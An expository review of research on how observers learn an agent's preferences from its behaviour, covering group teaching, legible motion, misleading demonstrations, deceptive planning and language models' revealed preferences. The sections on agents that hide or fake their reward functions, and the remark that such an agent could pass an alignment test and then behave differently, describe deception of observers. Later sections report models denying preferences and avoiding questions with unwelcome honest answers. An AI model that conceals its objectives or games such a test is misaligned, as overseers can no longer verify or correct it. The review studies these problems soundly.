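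If the teacher demonstrates action $a$ in situation 1, B learns the wrong policy, and if the teacher demonstrates $b$ there, A learns the wrong policy. The teacher could leave out situation 1 and show only action $b$ in situation 2. Both learners would then know that situation 5 is better than situation 4, but not how either situation compares with situation 3, so neither learner would know what to do in situation 1.

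The condition doesn't always hold. The argument for it assumes that learners can't work out what to do in a situation they haven't seen, but the learners in the proof of the theorem do that in $s_0$. If $s_0$ is better than $s_1$, the learners' best policies differ, yet both can learn all they need from one demonstration, because it shows only situations in which they agree about the facts. Designers can do the same. If two passengers disagree about how well a car brakes in the rain, the car can show both of them on a dry road how it weighs closeness against delay.

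Melo and Lopes also consider learners who differ in patience or in the features they use. Patience can matter as much as the facts do, since in the example a learner with $\gamma$ below 0.5 chooses $b$ even if $a$ always works. Different features are harmless as long as they can express the same reward functions. Suppose one observer scores the delivery robot's routes by steps and mud tiles, and another by clean tiles and mud tiles. A penalty of 1 per step and an extra 3 per mud tile is the same as 1 per clean tile and 4 per mud tile, so both observers can learn the same thing from a detour.

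### A shared lesson with private additions

Since a single demonstration may fail, Lopes and Melo combine shared and private teaching. The 2021 version of their algorithm, SplitTeach, has four steps:

1. Work out each learner's best policy under the true reward function.
2. Use set-cover teaching to find a short list of examples that would teach each learner its policy.
3. Show everyone the examples that appear on all the lists.
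4. Show each learner the rest of its own list separately.

In a class of three, every shared example saves two private ones. The savings therefore depend on how much the lists overlap.

The simulated tasks included brushing teeth, where one learner couldn't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time, and adding numbers, where one learner had to write down the carried digit. Others were randomly generated. In the 2019 tests, the combined method taught every learner perfectly. It needed 30% fewer examples than separate teaching on the random tasks and 11% fewer for brushing teeth, but no fewer for adding numbers or when the learners differed in patience. In the 2021 tests, it again needed 30% fewer on the random tasks, and 43% fewer with three learners, two of whom were alike. Melo and Lopes write that it again saved nothing for adding numbers or with different levels of patience, but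 their table shows savings of 46% for adding numbers and 25% for different levels of patience.

A second algorithm, JointTeach, gives the whole class one demonstration and allows some mistakes. It searches for the demonstration that minimises the learners' total squared loss of reward, but it may find one that is only better than similar demonstrations. On the random tasks, it used half as many examples as separate teaching. The average loss was 2.0, compared with at least 4.1 when the teacher treated both learners as identical.

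These results don't transfer directly to people watching a robot. The teacher knew each program's model of the world exactly, which Melo and Lopes admit is unrealistic for people. The programs were also learning to do a task themselves, so two of them could act differently and both be right. People watching a robot are all predicting the same machine, so if their predictions differ, at least one of them is wrong.

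The programs also never revise their models of the world. Suppose learner B, which assumes that action $a$ works 5% of the time, sees a robot choose it in situation 1. B infers that the reward in situation 5 must be at least 3.2 times the reward in situation 3, although the real ratio is 2. A person would see the action work at the first attempt and would probably drop the 5% assumption.

### Fast and slow learners

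People may also agree about the world but learn at different speeds. In *Understanding Robot Minds*, Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024) imagine an emergency team building shelters after an earthquake with help from a robot that fetches supplies. The team needs to learn quickly how the robot weighs rubble, distance and recharging. Everyone sees the same demonstrations, takes the same tests and gets feedback.

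Jayaraman and colleagues took the particle filter that Lee and colleagues had used to track one person's beliefs and extended it to a group. The robot can choose its next demonstration to suit the member who knows least, the member who knows most, or one of two pooled beliefs. The common belief represents what all members believe, and the joint belief represents what at least one of them believes.

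Suppose three people take a test on the two-action detour around mud. Two answer correctly, and the third draws a route through the mud. Suppose also that each answer halves the plausibility of any guess it contradicts. The third person's answer contradicts the guess that mud is as bad as three actions, and the two correct answers contradict the guess that it is as bad as one.

- **Common belief.** The program multiplies the effects of all the answers, so the guess of three actions ends up twice as plausible as the guess of one.
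- **Joint belief.** For each guess, the program uses only the person whose answers fit it best. Both guesses remain equally plausible, because somebody might believe either.

The joint belief therefore covers more possible misunderstandings, and it led to the most informative demonstrations in the simulations. If the members' answers have nothing in common, the program forms the common belief by leaving out the members whose answers conflict with the rest, and they may be the people who most need help.

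Jayaraman and colleagues simulated 300 teams of three novices, three proficient learners or a mixture. They used data from Lee and colleagues' participants to estimate how fast each type learns. Each round of teaching consisted of demonstrations, tests and feedback on one concept, and the team moved on only when everyone had learned it.

Teaching the whole team together took 7.7 rounds on average, while teaching its three members one after another took 17.1, or 5.7 per person. Group teaching therefore took less of the robot's time but more of each learner's. Learners ended with about the same knowledge, scoring 0.64 after group teaching and 0.59 after separate teaching, where 1 means that all of a learner's remaining guesses fit the robot's behaviour.

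The robot's choice among the four group strategies had no significant overall effect on the number of rounds (p = 0.74) or on knowledge (p = 0.16). However, all-proficient teams learned more when the robot taught to a pooled belief, while all-novice teams learned more when it taught to an individual's belief. Mixed teams, for which pooled beliefs seem most useful, showed similar trends but no significant differences. Teaching to the joint belief kept the number of rounds similar across different teams, which could help if a robot has limited time and doesn't know how fast people learn.

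Teaching was easier in the simulation than it would be with people, because the simulated learners updated their beliefs by almost the same rule that the teacher assumed, started with the same beliefs and never talked to one another. In an earlier paper, *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues outlined an online study with people in which teaching would continue until every member of the group had learned enough, for instance 80% of what there was to know. That seems a sensible goal for an emergency team, which may not have time to understand the robot perfectly.

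### Five seats at one table

In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni tested with people what happens when a robot favours one member of an audience, though they studied goals rather than preferences. They showed 300 people online videos of a robot waiter heading for one of two restaurant tables. Participants saw the scene from each of five seats at the same table and moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was approaching.

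The standard formula for goal legibility rewards early clarity, which is wasted if the diner is facing the other way. Taylor and colleagues therefore replaced the weight on early moments with a measure of visibility:

$$V = \max\left(1 - \frac{|\theta|}{60^\circ},\ 0\right)$$

The angle $\theta$ measures how far the robot is from the centre of the diner's view. Visibility is 1 straight ahead and falls to 0 at the edge of a 120-degree field of view. The path for each seat and destination is the one with the highest score in a large sample.

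The fitted paths helped people in the seats with the worst views. From the worst seat, the standard path to the diner's own table was in view 25% of the time, and the fitted path 43%. People in the two worst seats were correct about where the robot was going for longer before it arrived. People in the two seats with the best views did not benefit when the robot was coming to their table. The fitted paths also caused more moments of confusion in three of the five seats, perhaps because a sharp turn made the robot look as if it would drive past.

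Paths fitted to one seat often served people in other seats less well than paths fitted to their own seats, but the difference was significant only when the robot was going to the other table. Distance from the fitted seat didn't explain who was served less well. Of the two people next to that seat, the one with the better view of the robot's approach consistently did better.

A robot could try to plan for all five seats, but it would need a rule for combining them. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Wait Wait, Nonverbally Tell Me*, consider adding up the diners' visibility or using the lowest value at each moment. Suppose one path has a visibility of 1 for a diner with a good view and 0.1 for a diner with a poor one, while another path has 0.5 for both. A robot using the sum would take the first path, which the second diner can hardly see. If it used the minimum, it would take the equal path,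 even if ten people had the good view and only one had the poor one. Taylor and colleagues suggest the robot may have to choose whom to serve, for example only the people at the table it is approaching.

Observers also need to see a robot's behaviour to learn its preferences. A diner can't learn how a robot waiter weighs speed against spilled soup from a detour it makes behind their back. Choosing which diners to show is less pressing for preferences than for goals, though. The waiter's goal changes with every trip, so each diner needs to understand it before the robot arrives. Its trade-offs stay the same, so it can show its caution to one side of the room now and to the other side on the next trip. The robot also has to take care that a path it chose for visibility doesn't look like a preference, since someone who sees it go the long way round may conclude that it avoids crowded aisles.

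### Observers who should not understand

So far, every observer was meant to understand the agent. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) consider an agent that tries to reveal its goal to cooperative observers and hide it from adversaries. Their planners can produce behaviour that does both if they are given what each side can sense and already knows.

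Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, apply the idea to movement. Each observer $o$ sees only part of the area and has a motive $M_o$ between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). The agent looks for the trajectory that maximises

$$\sum_{M_o \ge 0} M_o\, L_o(\xi) + \sum_{M_o < 0} |M_o|\,(1 - L_o(\xi))$$

where $L_o$ is goal legibility calculated from what that observer can see. To keep a hostile observer from guessing its goal, the agent can head for a decoy at first or stay out of sight.

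The table shows the legibility scores from three of the simulations, each with one friendly and one hostile observer. In the first, the agent avoided the hostile observer's view. In the other two, one observer's view lay entirely inside the other's, and the agent used a decoy.

| Views and motives | Friendly observer: straight path | Friendly: planned path | Hostile observer: straight path | Hostile: planned path |
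|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping, motives 1 and −1 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0 |
| One inside the other, motives 1 and −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| One inside the other, motives 0.25 and −1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

When the agent could slip past the hostile observer, the friendly one also understood it better. When it couldn't, both observers understood it less well than if it had gone straight. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, because two observers who see the same movement and reason in the same way must reach the same conclusion. An agent can lead them to different conclusions only if they see or know different things. The observers here were formulas with fixed positions and known motives, so the simulations don't show whether people would be fooled or would warn one another.

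Something similar could happen with preferences. A passenger benefits from knowing that a car is cautious, but in Ma and Zhang's driving study, aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of automated cars. A trade-off is harder to hide than a goal, which needs to stay secret only until the agent arrives. A car shows its caution whenever it gives way, so it could hide that caution from other drivers only by giving way less. It would be easier to tell the passenger privately, as Tesla does with the profile name on its screen.

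### A common core, separate demonstrations or words

For most audiences, it is most efficient to show everyone a common core of demonstrations, set in situations where people agree about what the agent can do. Ana, Ben and Cleo all moved closer to the truth after seeing the delivery robot cross the mud, though by very different amounts. The drawback is that everyone moves at the pace of the slowest observer, and a misunderstanding that only one person has may go uncorrected. The core can also be so small that sharing examples saves nothing, as in the 2019 addition task.

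Separate demonstrations can correct each person's mistakes, but the agent's effort grows with the size of the audience, and someone has to find out what each person believes. They suit a car with one regular owner, who can take a few tests to show what they believe. They are hardly possible on a pavement, because the robot doesn't know the passers-by and everyone else can see a demonstration meant for one of them. Making behaviour clearer also tends to make the agent less efficient, as *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* notes of earlier work, so a robot that exaggerated its behaviour for each observer in turn would lose time with every demonstration.

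Words and other explicit signals can reach people who can't see or interpret the movement. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the waiter could display the number of the table it is going to. When asked how they would make their path clear if they were the server, 156 of their 300 participants mentioned eye contact or gaze. For preferences, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) distinguishes between explaining the features and their weights directly and demonstrating the behaviour they lead to.

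Too many signals distract or annoy people, so the planner in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018), which combines signals with movement, applies a fixed penalty to each signal. Stating the weights can also mislead people. Lee's participants who received only the weights felt they understood the robot but predicted its behaviour badly.

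Words may convey facts about the agent better than they convey its weights. Dan learned nothing from the robot's detour because he thought its wheels couldn't cross mud. A sign saying that they can would let him learn from the same demonstrations as everyone else, without the robot taking any extra steps. But the designer has to know about the misunderstanding to correct it on the sign.

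## When does a display of preferences mislead?

A display of an agent's behaviour can mislead people even when everyone is honest, if the examples are few or one-sided. It can also mislead them if someone picked the examples to make a good impression, or if the agent acts in a way that hides its reward function.

### Honest examples that mislead

Passengers in the motorway study who had only seen the car merge ahead expected it to always do so. The gap in the examples misled them, although nobody had meant to deceive them.

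A feature that varies from one example to the next causes a different mistake. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and passes a laptop at various distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright. A passenger whose car leaves a wide gap to one cyclist and a narrow gap to the next has the same problem. The car may give cyclists little weight, or oncoming traffic may have forced it closer the second time.

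Safety measures can make honest displays one-sided too. In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) showed people simulations of a robot arm's possible movements, because a real arm would have needed a safety filter and could then have shown only acceptable behaviour. They cite work which found that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour score bad behaviour too highly. People who watch a filtered robot might likewise mistake the filter's effects for the robot's preferences.

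Behaviour can also look right until the surroundings change. In the user study from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections to a robot arm's behaviour. A correction could fix the current movement at once, but a later change in the environment could expose a new mismatch with what the person wanted.

### True examples chosen to impress

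Two shops sell the same delivery robot, for which a mud tile is as bad as three extra actions. One shop wants customers to think the robot is clean, so its brochure shows only detours around mud. The other wants them to think it is fast, so its brochure shows only mud crossings. Customers initially think a mud tile is equally likely to be as bad as 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 5, 7 or 9 extra actions. The last two columns show how likely they think the robot is to go round a single mud tile.

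| What customers have seen | Possibilities left | Two-action detour | Four-action detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All eight | 75% | 38% |
| "Clean" brochure: detours of two actions round one tile and eight actions round three | 3, 3.5, 5, 7, 9 | 100% | 60% |
| "Fast" brochure: crossings of one tile to save four actions and three tiles to save ten | 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 | 50% | 0% |
| The robot's real behaviour | 3 | 100% | 0% |

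Each brochure rules out some wrong answers and makes the true figure more probable, but the clean brochure makes customers worse at predicting the four-action map, and the fast one makes them worse at predicting the two-action map. A customer who read both would know that the figure is 3.

This kind of deception is hard to detect because each example is genuine. The robot drove every route in the brochures, and every route was the best one under its weights, so an inspector who checked the clips one by one would find nothing wrong. A longer brochure wouldn't help either, since a hundred two-action detours reveal no more than one does. A missing situation doesn't prove bad intent, because an honest HIGHLIGHTS summary might leave out the same maps.

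A customer who knew which maps the clean shop had tried, and what it wanted to show, could work out the truth. If a mud tile were as bad as 3.5 actions, the robot would have taken ten extra actions to avoid three tiles, and the shop would have put that detour in the brochure. The detour's absence rules out 3.5 and above, which leaves only 3. But customers rarely know what a seller tried and left out.

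### Agents that hide their reward function

An agent may have good reasons to keep its preferences private. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of forest rangers, whose patrol routes could show poachers where the animals are.

Military theorists distinguish between hiding the truth and showing something false. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, built agents that hide the truth. Each agent has one real reward function and several fake ones that an observer might believe in. At every step, the more economical of their two designs works as follows:

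1. It discards any action that makes no progress under its real reward function.
2. For each remaining action, it calculates how probable an observer would then find each reward function $r_i$, given the behaviour $o$ so far.
3. It takes the action that leaves the observer most uncertain, as measured by entropy:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left(-\sum_i P(r_i \mid o, a)\,\log_2 P(r_i \mid o, a)\right)$$

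4. It stops considering a fake reward function once the action would lead away from that function's rewards.

(The formula that Liu and colleagues print minimises this quantity, but their explanation makes it clear that they mean to maximise it.)

A driver may want to hide which of three possible destinations is the real one. One road would leave an observer with equal odds on all three, an entropy of 1.58 bits. Another would make the observer 80% sure of one destination and 10% sure of each of the others, an entropy of 0.92 bits. The driver takes the first road if it also leads towards the real destination. Early in a trip, many roads are reasonable for several destinations, so staying ambiguous adds little distance. Close to the destination, the driver has to reveal it or take a long detour.

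The second design adds points for actions that don't make sense under any of the reward functions. It hid the destination better from a simple recognition program, but at its most deceptive setting, some paths were more than four times as long as necessary.

Liu and colleagues also tested the agents on 69 people recruited online, after warning them that the agent might be hiding its destination. Each person saw 38 partial paths and judged how likely each destination was. When people had seen a quarter of the path, they did little better than chance, even with an honest agent. The deceptive agents misled people more with five possible destinations than with three. With three destinations and three-quarters of the path visible, people were more accurate about the ambiguous agent than about the honest one, but by less than three percentage points.

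Early on, people also rated at least one wrong destination as more likely than the honest agent's real one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the warning made participants suspicious. But guessing could give the same result, because their measure compares the real destination with whichever wrong one got the highest rating. They report no significance tests for the experiment with people, and participants had little incentive to try hard.

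The reward functions in this study differed only in the destination. Chirra and colleagues prove that acting more randomly fails to hide a trade-off from a common form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Suppose an agent acts as randomly as it can while keeping its average reward above some minimum. An observer who knows how often the agent takes each action in each situation can still recover a reward function that ranks all policies in the right order. The only exception is an agent that ignores reward and acts completely at random.

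The delivery robot's mistakes reveal its mud penalty even if it acts very erratically, with $\beta = 0.1$. It then takes the two-action detour 52.5% of the time and crosses the mud just as often when the detour takes four actions, so the observer can still infer a penalty of three. The noise only means that the observer needs more trips, about 1,600 on each map, to be reasonably sure that the rates differ from 50%.

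Chirra and colleagues therefore have the agent display false preferences. Their algorithm gives it points for behaving unlike its best policy, provided its real reward doesn't fall below a minimum. A delivery robot that is allowed to lose half a point per trip could take every second four-action detour and cross the mud the other times. An observer who assumed that this behaviour reflected the robot's real preferences would think that crossing and detouring were equally good, and that mud was as bad as four actions.

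In simulations, the reward function that an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program recovered had a correlation of 0.03 to 0.30 with the real one, depending on the environment. An existing method that adds noise hid the real function nearly as well (0.09 to 0.31), and another version of the new algorithm hid it less well (0.22 to 0.67). The new algorithm's clearer advantage is that the designer can set how much reward to give up. Chirra and colleagues also tested two observer programs designed to allow for deception, and neither did better than ordinary IRL. Both were simple, so a more sophisticated observer might do better.

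*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) proves limits on how much reward an agent loses by deceiving an observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning. The agent may want the observer to reach any false conclusion, to reach a particular one, or to confuse two objectives. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers observers who learn.

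### Looking at critical states

Observers can protect themselves by asking to see the situations that matter most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted people to trust a policy as far as it deserves and no further. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

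The formula uses the expected total reward $Q$, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but compares the best action with the average one instead of the worst. The designer chooses the threshold $t$. A moment on the motorway is critical when the car in front brakes hard, but not when no other cars are nearby.

The first study tested what people notice, using 72 participants in six groups. Five groups saw a few critical states of a program that plays the video game Pong. One saw a correct set, one saw a set with an important state missing, two saw sets that included an unimportant state, and one saw the program make a wrong move. The sixth group learned only that the program won 95% of its games.

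People who saw the wrong move trusted the program much less than those who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001). A missing state had no significant effect on trust. People in the groups with a missing or an unimportant state were somewhat more inclined to take control at critical moments, but this could have been chance (p = 0.11). With only about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it gives little reason to hope that customers will notice when a display leaves out a state.

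The second study compared ways of introducing people to two simulated self-driving cars. The better car had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once in 700 time steps on average. The worse one had trained for 3,000 rounds, crashed once in 640 steps, and failed in a few simple situations that the better car could handle. Sixty people saw both cars, one group in ten critical states, another in random states, and the third in one minute of continuous driving. To avoid near-duplicates among the critical states, the researchers sorted each car's most critical moments into ten clusters and showed the most critical one from each.

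Participants then rated how likely they were to take control in new situations. Only those who had seen critical states gave significantly higher ratings for the worse car than for the better one (p = 0.001). They also rated the better car as more trustworthy, but not significantly. They were less likely than the other groups to take control of either car, so seeing critical states increased trust even in the worse one.

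This method works best for exposing poor ability, and it needs viewers who know the task well enough to spot a mistake. Like HIGHLIGHTS, it reveals less about trade-offs and relies on the agent's own estimates, so the observer still depends on the agent for the examples.

### A driving test for trade-offs

Observers can guard better against selective examples by choosing the situations themselves. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test. They use the inequalities from Brown and Niekum's set-cover teaching to check whether a robot's trade-offs match a person's, meaning that everything the robot might do is also optimal under the person's reward function. They don't try to find the robot's exact weights.

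The test has three steps:

1. For every situation, write down the inequalities that make the person's preferred actions strictly better than the rest.
2. Remove every inequality that follows from the others.
3. Check whether the robot's weights satisfy those that remain. If they all hold, the robot is aligned in that environment.

The inequalities have to be strict to exclude a robot with all its weights at zero, which could do anything.

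Suppose the owner of a delivery robot thinks that a mud tile is as bad as three extra actions and cares about the four maps from the brochures. As before, $w_a$ is the robot's weight on each action and $w_m$ its weight on each mud tile. The maps give four inequalities:

| Map | What the owner wants | Condition on the robot's weights |
|---|---|---|
| One tile, two-action detour | Detour | $2w_a > w_m$ |
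| One tile, four-action detour | Crossing | $w_m > 4w_a$ |
| Three tiles, eight-action detour | Detour | $8w_a > 3w_m$ |
| Three tiles, ten-action detour | Crossing | $3w_m > 10w_a$ |

The last two imply the first two. They also imply that $8w_a > 10w_a$, which is true only if $w_a$ is negative, so they rule out a robot that prefers extra actions. It is therefore enough to ask whether the robot would go eight actions out of its way to avoid three mud tiles, and whether it would go ten. The answers should be yes and no. A robot for which each mud tile is as bad as 2.5 actions would not go eight, because three tiles are only as bad as 7.5 actions. If each tile were as bad as five actions, the robot would go ten.

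A robot with a figure of 3.25 passes the test, although its weights differ slightly from the owner's. It behaves as the owner wants on all four maps, but passing guarantees this only in the environment the test was built for. On a new map with five mud tiles and a 16-action detour, the robot would take the detour, because its total for crossing the mud is 16.25. The owner would want it to cross, because the total under the owner's weights is only 15.

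Brown and colleagues prove that this kind of test works efficiently if the robot is rational, always taking an action that is best under its own reward function, and if that function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. The tester can ask for the weights directly, which takes one question, or ask for the robot's reward in chosen situations, which takes at most $k$ questions for $k$ features. The tester can also ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers, as in the example.

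They also prove that a tester who can build environments at will needs only two to cover every environment with the same situations and rewards, up to a chosen tolerance. In each situation, the robot can stay where it is or accept a gamble between the best and worst situations. If the owner values a situation at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a tolerance of 0.05, the robot should refuse a 55% chance of the best outcome and accept a 65% chance. In every situation, the first environment offers the gamble the robot should refuse, and the second offers the one it should accept. The proof doesn't need known features, but the robot has to reveal its choice in every situation in both environments.

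Unless we assume a robot is rational, no finite number of observed actions can prove that it is aligned. A robot that chooses by coin flip passes the two-question test one time in four, and would pass a ten-question test about once in a thousand. In simulated grids where the tester could only observe actions, the most accurate tests were set-cover demonstrations with the answers hidden. Tests made from critical states needed many more questions, because many of those states were critical for the same reason.

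In practice, people can't write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues used a program to collect preferences between simulated driving trajectories and build a test from them. When the preferences came from a simulated person, the best tests classified every car correctly, and one of these had only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy reached 72%, so the method is far from ready for use in licensing cars.

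A driving test is a strong defence against a seller who picks the examples, but it also assumes that the robot answers honestly. An agent that sacrifices reward to hide its preferences isn't rational in the sense the test requires, and could pass it and then behave differently.

### Adding words to behaviour

Recent systems can provide information about their reward functions as well as act on them. The robot in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) exposes its current reward weights and its balance between exploration and safety. In one example, the balance shifts towards safety as the robot nears obstacles. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) instead infers a vehicle's weights from its choices and uses them to explain what the vehicle did and how it might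 have acted in other circumstances. Observers using this method don't have to rely on the manufacturer's account of the weights, but they still face all the limits on inference from behaviour.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains the examples chosen by HIGHLIGHTS by breaking the agent's expected reward into its parts. For the delivery robot, a clip of a crossing could show the trade-off with the figures "mud 3, detour 4".

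*Robots That Know What to Ask* compares words and behaviour most directly. Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug by moving it by hand. The robot had learned too little about one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. Before asking for new demonstrations, it either gave no guidance, performed the movement it currently rated best, or named the feature it was unsure about.

Most people concentrated on the feature after the robot named it, but they often misidentified the problem after watching the robot move. On a scale from 0 to 1, the robot's learned reward function improved by 0.021 with the explanation, but got worse by 0.016 after the movement and by 0.018 without guidance. Watching the robot was no better than having no guidance (p = 0.97).

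These figures overstate how much the explanation improved people's demonstrations. After an explanation, the learning program assumed that people had attended to the named feature, and it weighted their demonstrations accordingly. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation was also always correct, which a robot can't guarantee outside an experiment. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the movement, and two preferred no guidance.

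In *Asking Smarter Questions*, another 12 people chose between pairs of trajectories, with or without a sentence naming the feature in doubt. The sentence helped the robot learn their reward function (p < 0.001), made the questions easier and reduced the workload, though people's rankings showed no clear preference for it. But in simulations with one feature in doubt, its benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the simulated people attended only to the named feature and their answers no longer showed how to balance it against the others. One real participant also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature. This is a serious drawback when the aim is to convey a trade-off between features.

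Words can direct attention to what a demonstration leaves unclear and cover situations nobody has time to watch, but behaviour is harder to fake. A seller can print any number on a robot's box, whereas a robot that pretends to hate mud has to take a longer route to avoid it. Words can also give people false confidence, as they did Lee's participants who read only the weights.

Words are most useful when they make a claim that people can check against behaviour. A customer who reads on the box that a mud tile is as bad as three steps knows to ask for the maps with three mud tiles and detours of eight and ten steps, because three tiles should be as bad as nine steps. The clean brochure leaves out the map with the ten-step detour, and the fast brochure leaves out the one with the eight-step detour.

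## Can people read the preferences of language-model agents from what they do?

The delivery robot had one fixed penalty for mud. Its observers knew that only mud and steps counted, and what they learned on one map held on the next. A language-model agent, which uses a language model to choose actions such as searching the web or editing a file, may meet none of these conditions. Its trade-offs come from training on text and human feedback rather than from a written reward function, and rewording a request may change them.

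### Measuring preferences with forced choices

Researchers study a language model's revealed preferences to find out whether it makes stable trade-offs. Economists use this term for the preferences people show through their choices, as opposed to stated preferences, which people report. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to language models without assuming that they have experiences.

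The usual method is the forced choice, in which the model reads two options and has to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models such choices between 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented pairs in both orders, to balance out any habit of picking the first option. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the formula

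$$\Pr(\text{model picks } x) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

came as close as possible to how often the model chose $x$ over $y$. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in utility into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

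The formula fitted larger models' choices better, and those choices contained fewer cycles, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

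A list of utilities for 500 outcomes shows how a model ranks them but not why, because it doesn't break the outcomes down into features. To find trade-offs, Mazeika and colleagues varied quantities, such as the number of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country. According to these curves, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A user would be unlikely to discover this in conversation, because the model may deny having any such preference when asked directly.

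### How the format affects the choice

Averaging over both orders of a pair of options makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent, but a user who asks once sees only one order. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered 12 models pairs of identical investment portfolios. On an index where 1 means that a model treats both positions equally, nine of the 12 scored below 0.1. They point out that this bias does no harm when the options are identical. But it can also decide close calls, which reveal the most about a trade-off.

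Irrelevant options mattered too. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse, the odds between the first two shifted in every model. In other respects the choices were very consistent. The models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely produced cycles. After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk with one number, $\beta$:

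$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the portfolio's expected return and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, both in per cent. All 12 models were risk-averse, but $\beta$ varied nearly fourfold, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. The fitted formula predicts that Qwen will choose the riskier portfolio 73% of the time and Ministral will choose it 39% of the time. Someone who watched each model choose only once could therefore get the difference between them backwards.

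An observer can't rely on a model's name to infer its preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one model towards two different attitudes to risk, and in each case its choices closely matched the target.

Position also complicates the claim that more capable models are more coherent. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose which questions to answer and found fewer cycles in the more capable models. After they excluded six models with a strong position bias, the rank correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant. They prefer the figure for all 20 models because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but part of the improvement may come from weaker position bias rather than clearer preferences about the questions.

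### What models say and what they choose

Mazeika and colleagues call the models' forced choices stated preferences, because the models only answer questions about outcomes. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compare the general principles that models state with the decisions the models make in concrete scenarios, and treat those decisions as revealed preferences. For example, a model might judge whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and then decide what to do as the operator of a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the second case is just as hypothetical as the first.

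In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues made the models start on whatever task they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, the models chose the shorter one more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This gap was larger for more capable models. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A user who sees only the answers would miss this preference, because they wouldn't see which questions the model avoided.

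These choices have higher stakes than hypothetical ones, but it is unclear whether a longer task burdens a model at all. The questions' features are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues had the 20 models label the questions, for example by how unwelcome an honest answer would be, and the models agreed only moderately (0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). An observer who labels the questions differently may infer different preferences from the same choices.

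The apparent gap between the values models state and the choices they make also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the resulting value rankings often disagreed. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers counted only firm answers, the rankings agreed much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Forcing a choice can therefore produce a ranking even where a model has no firm preference.

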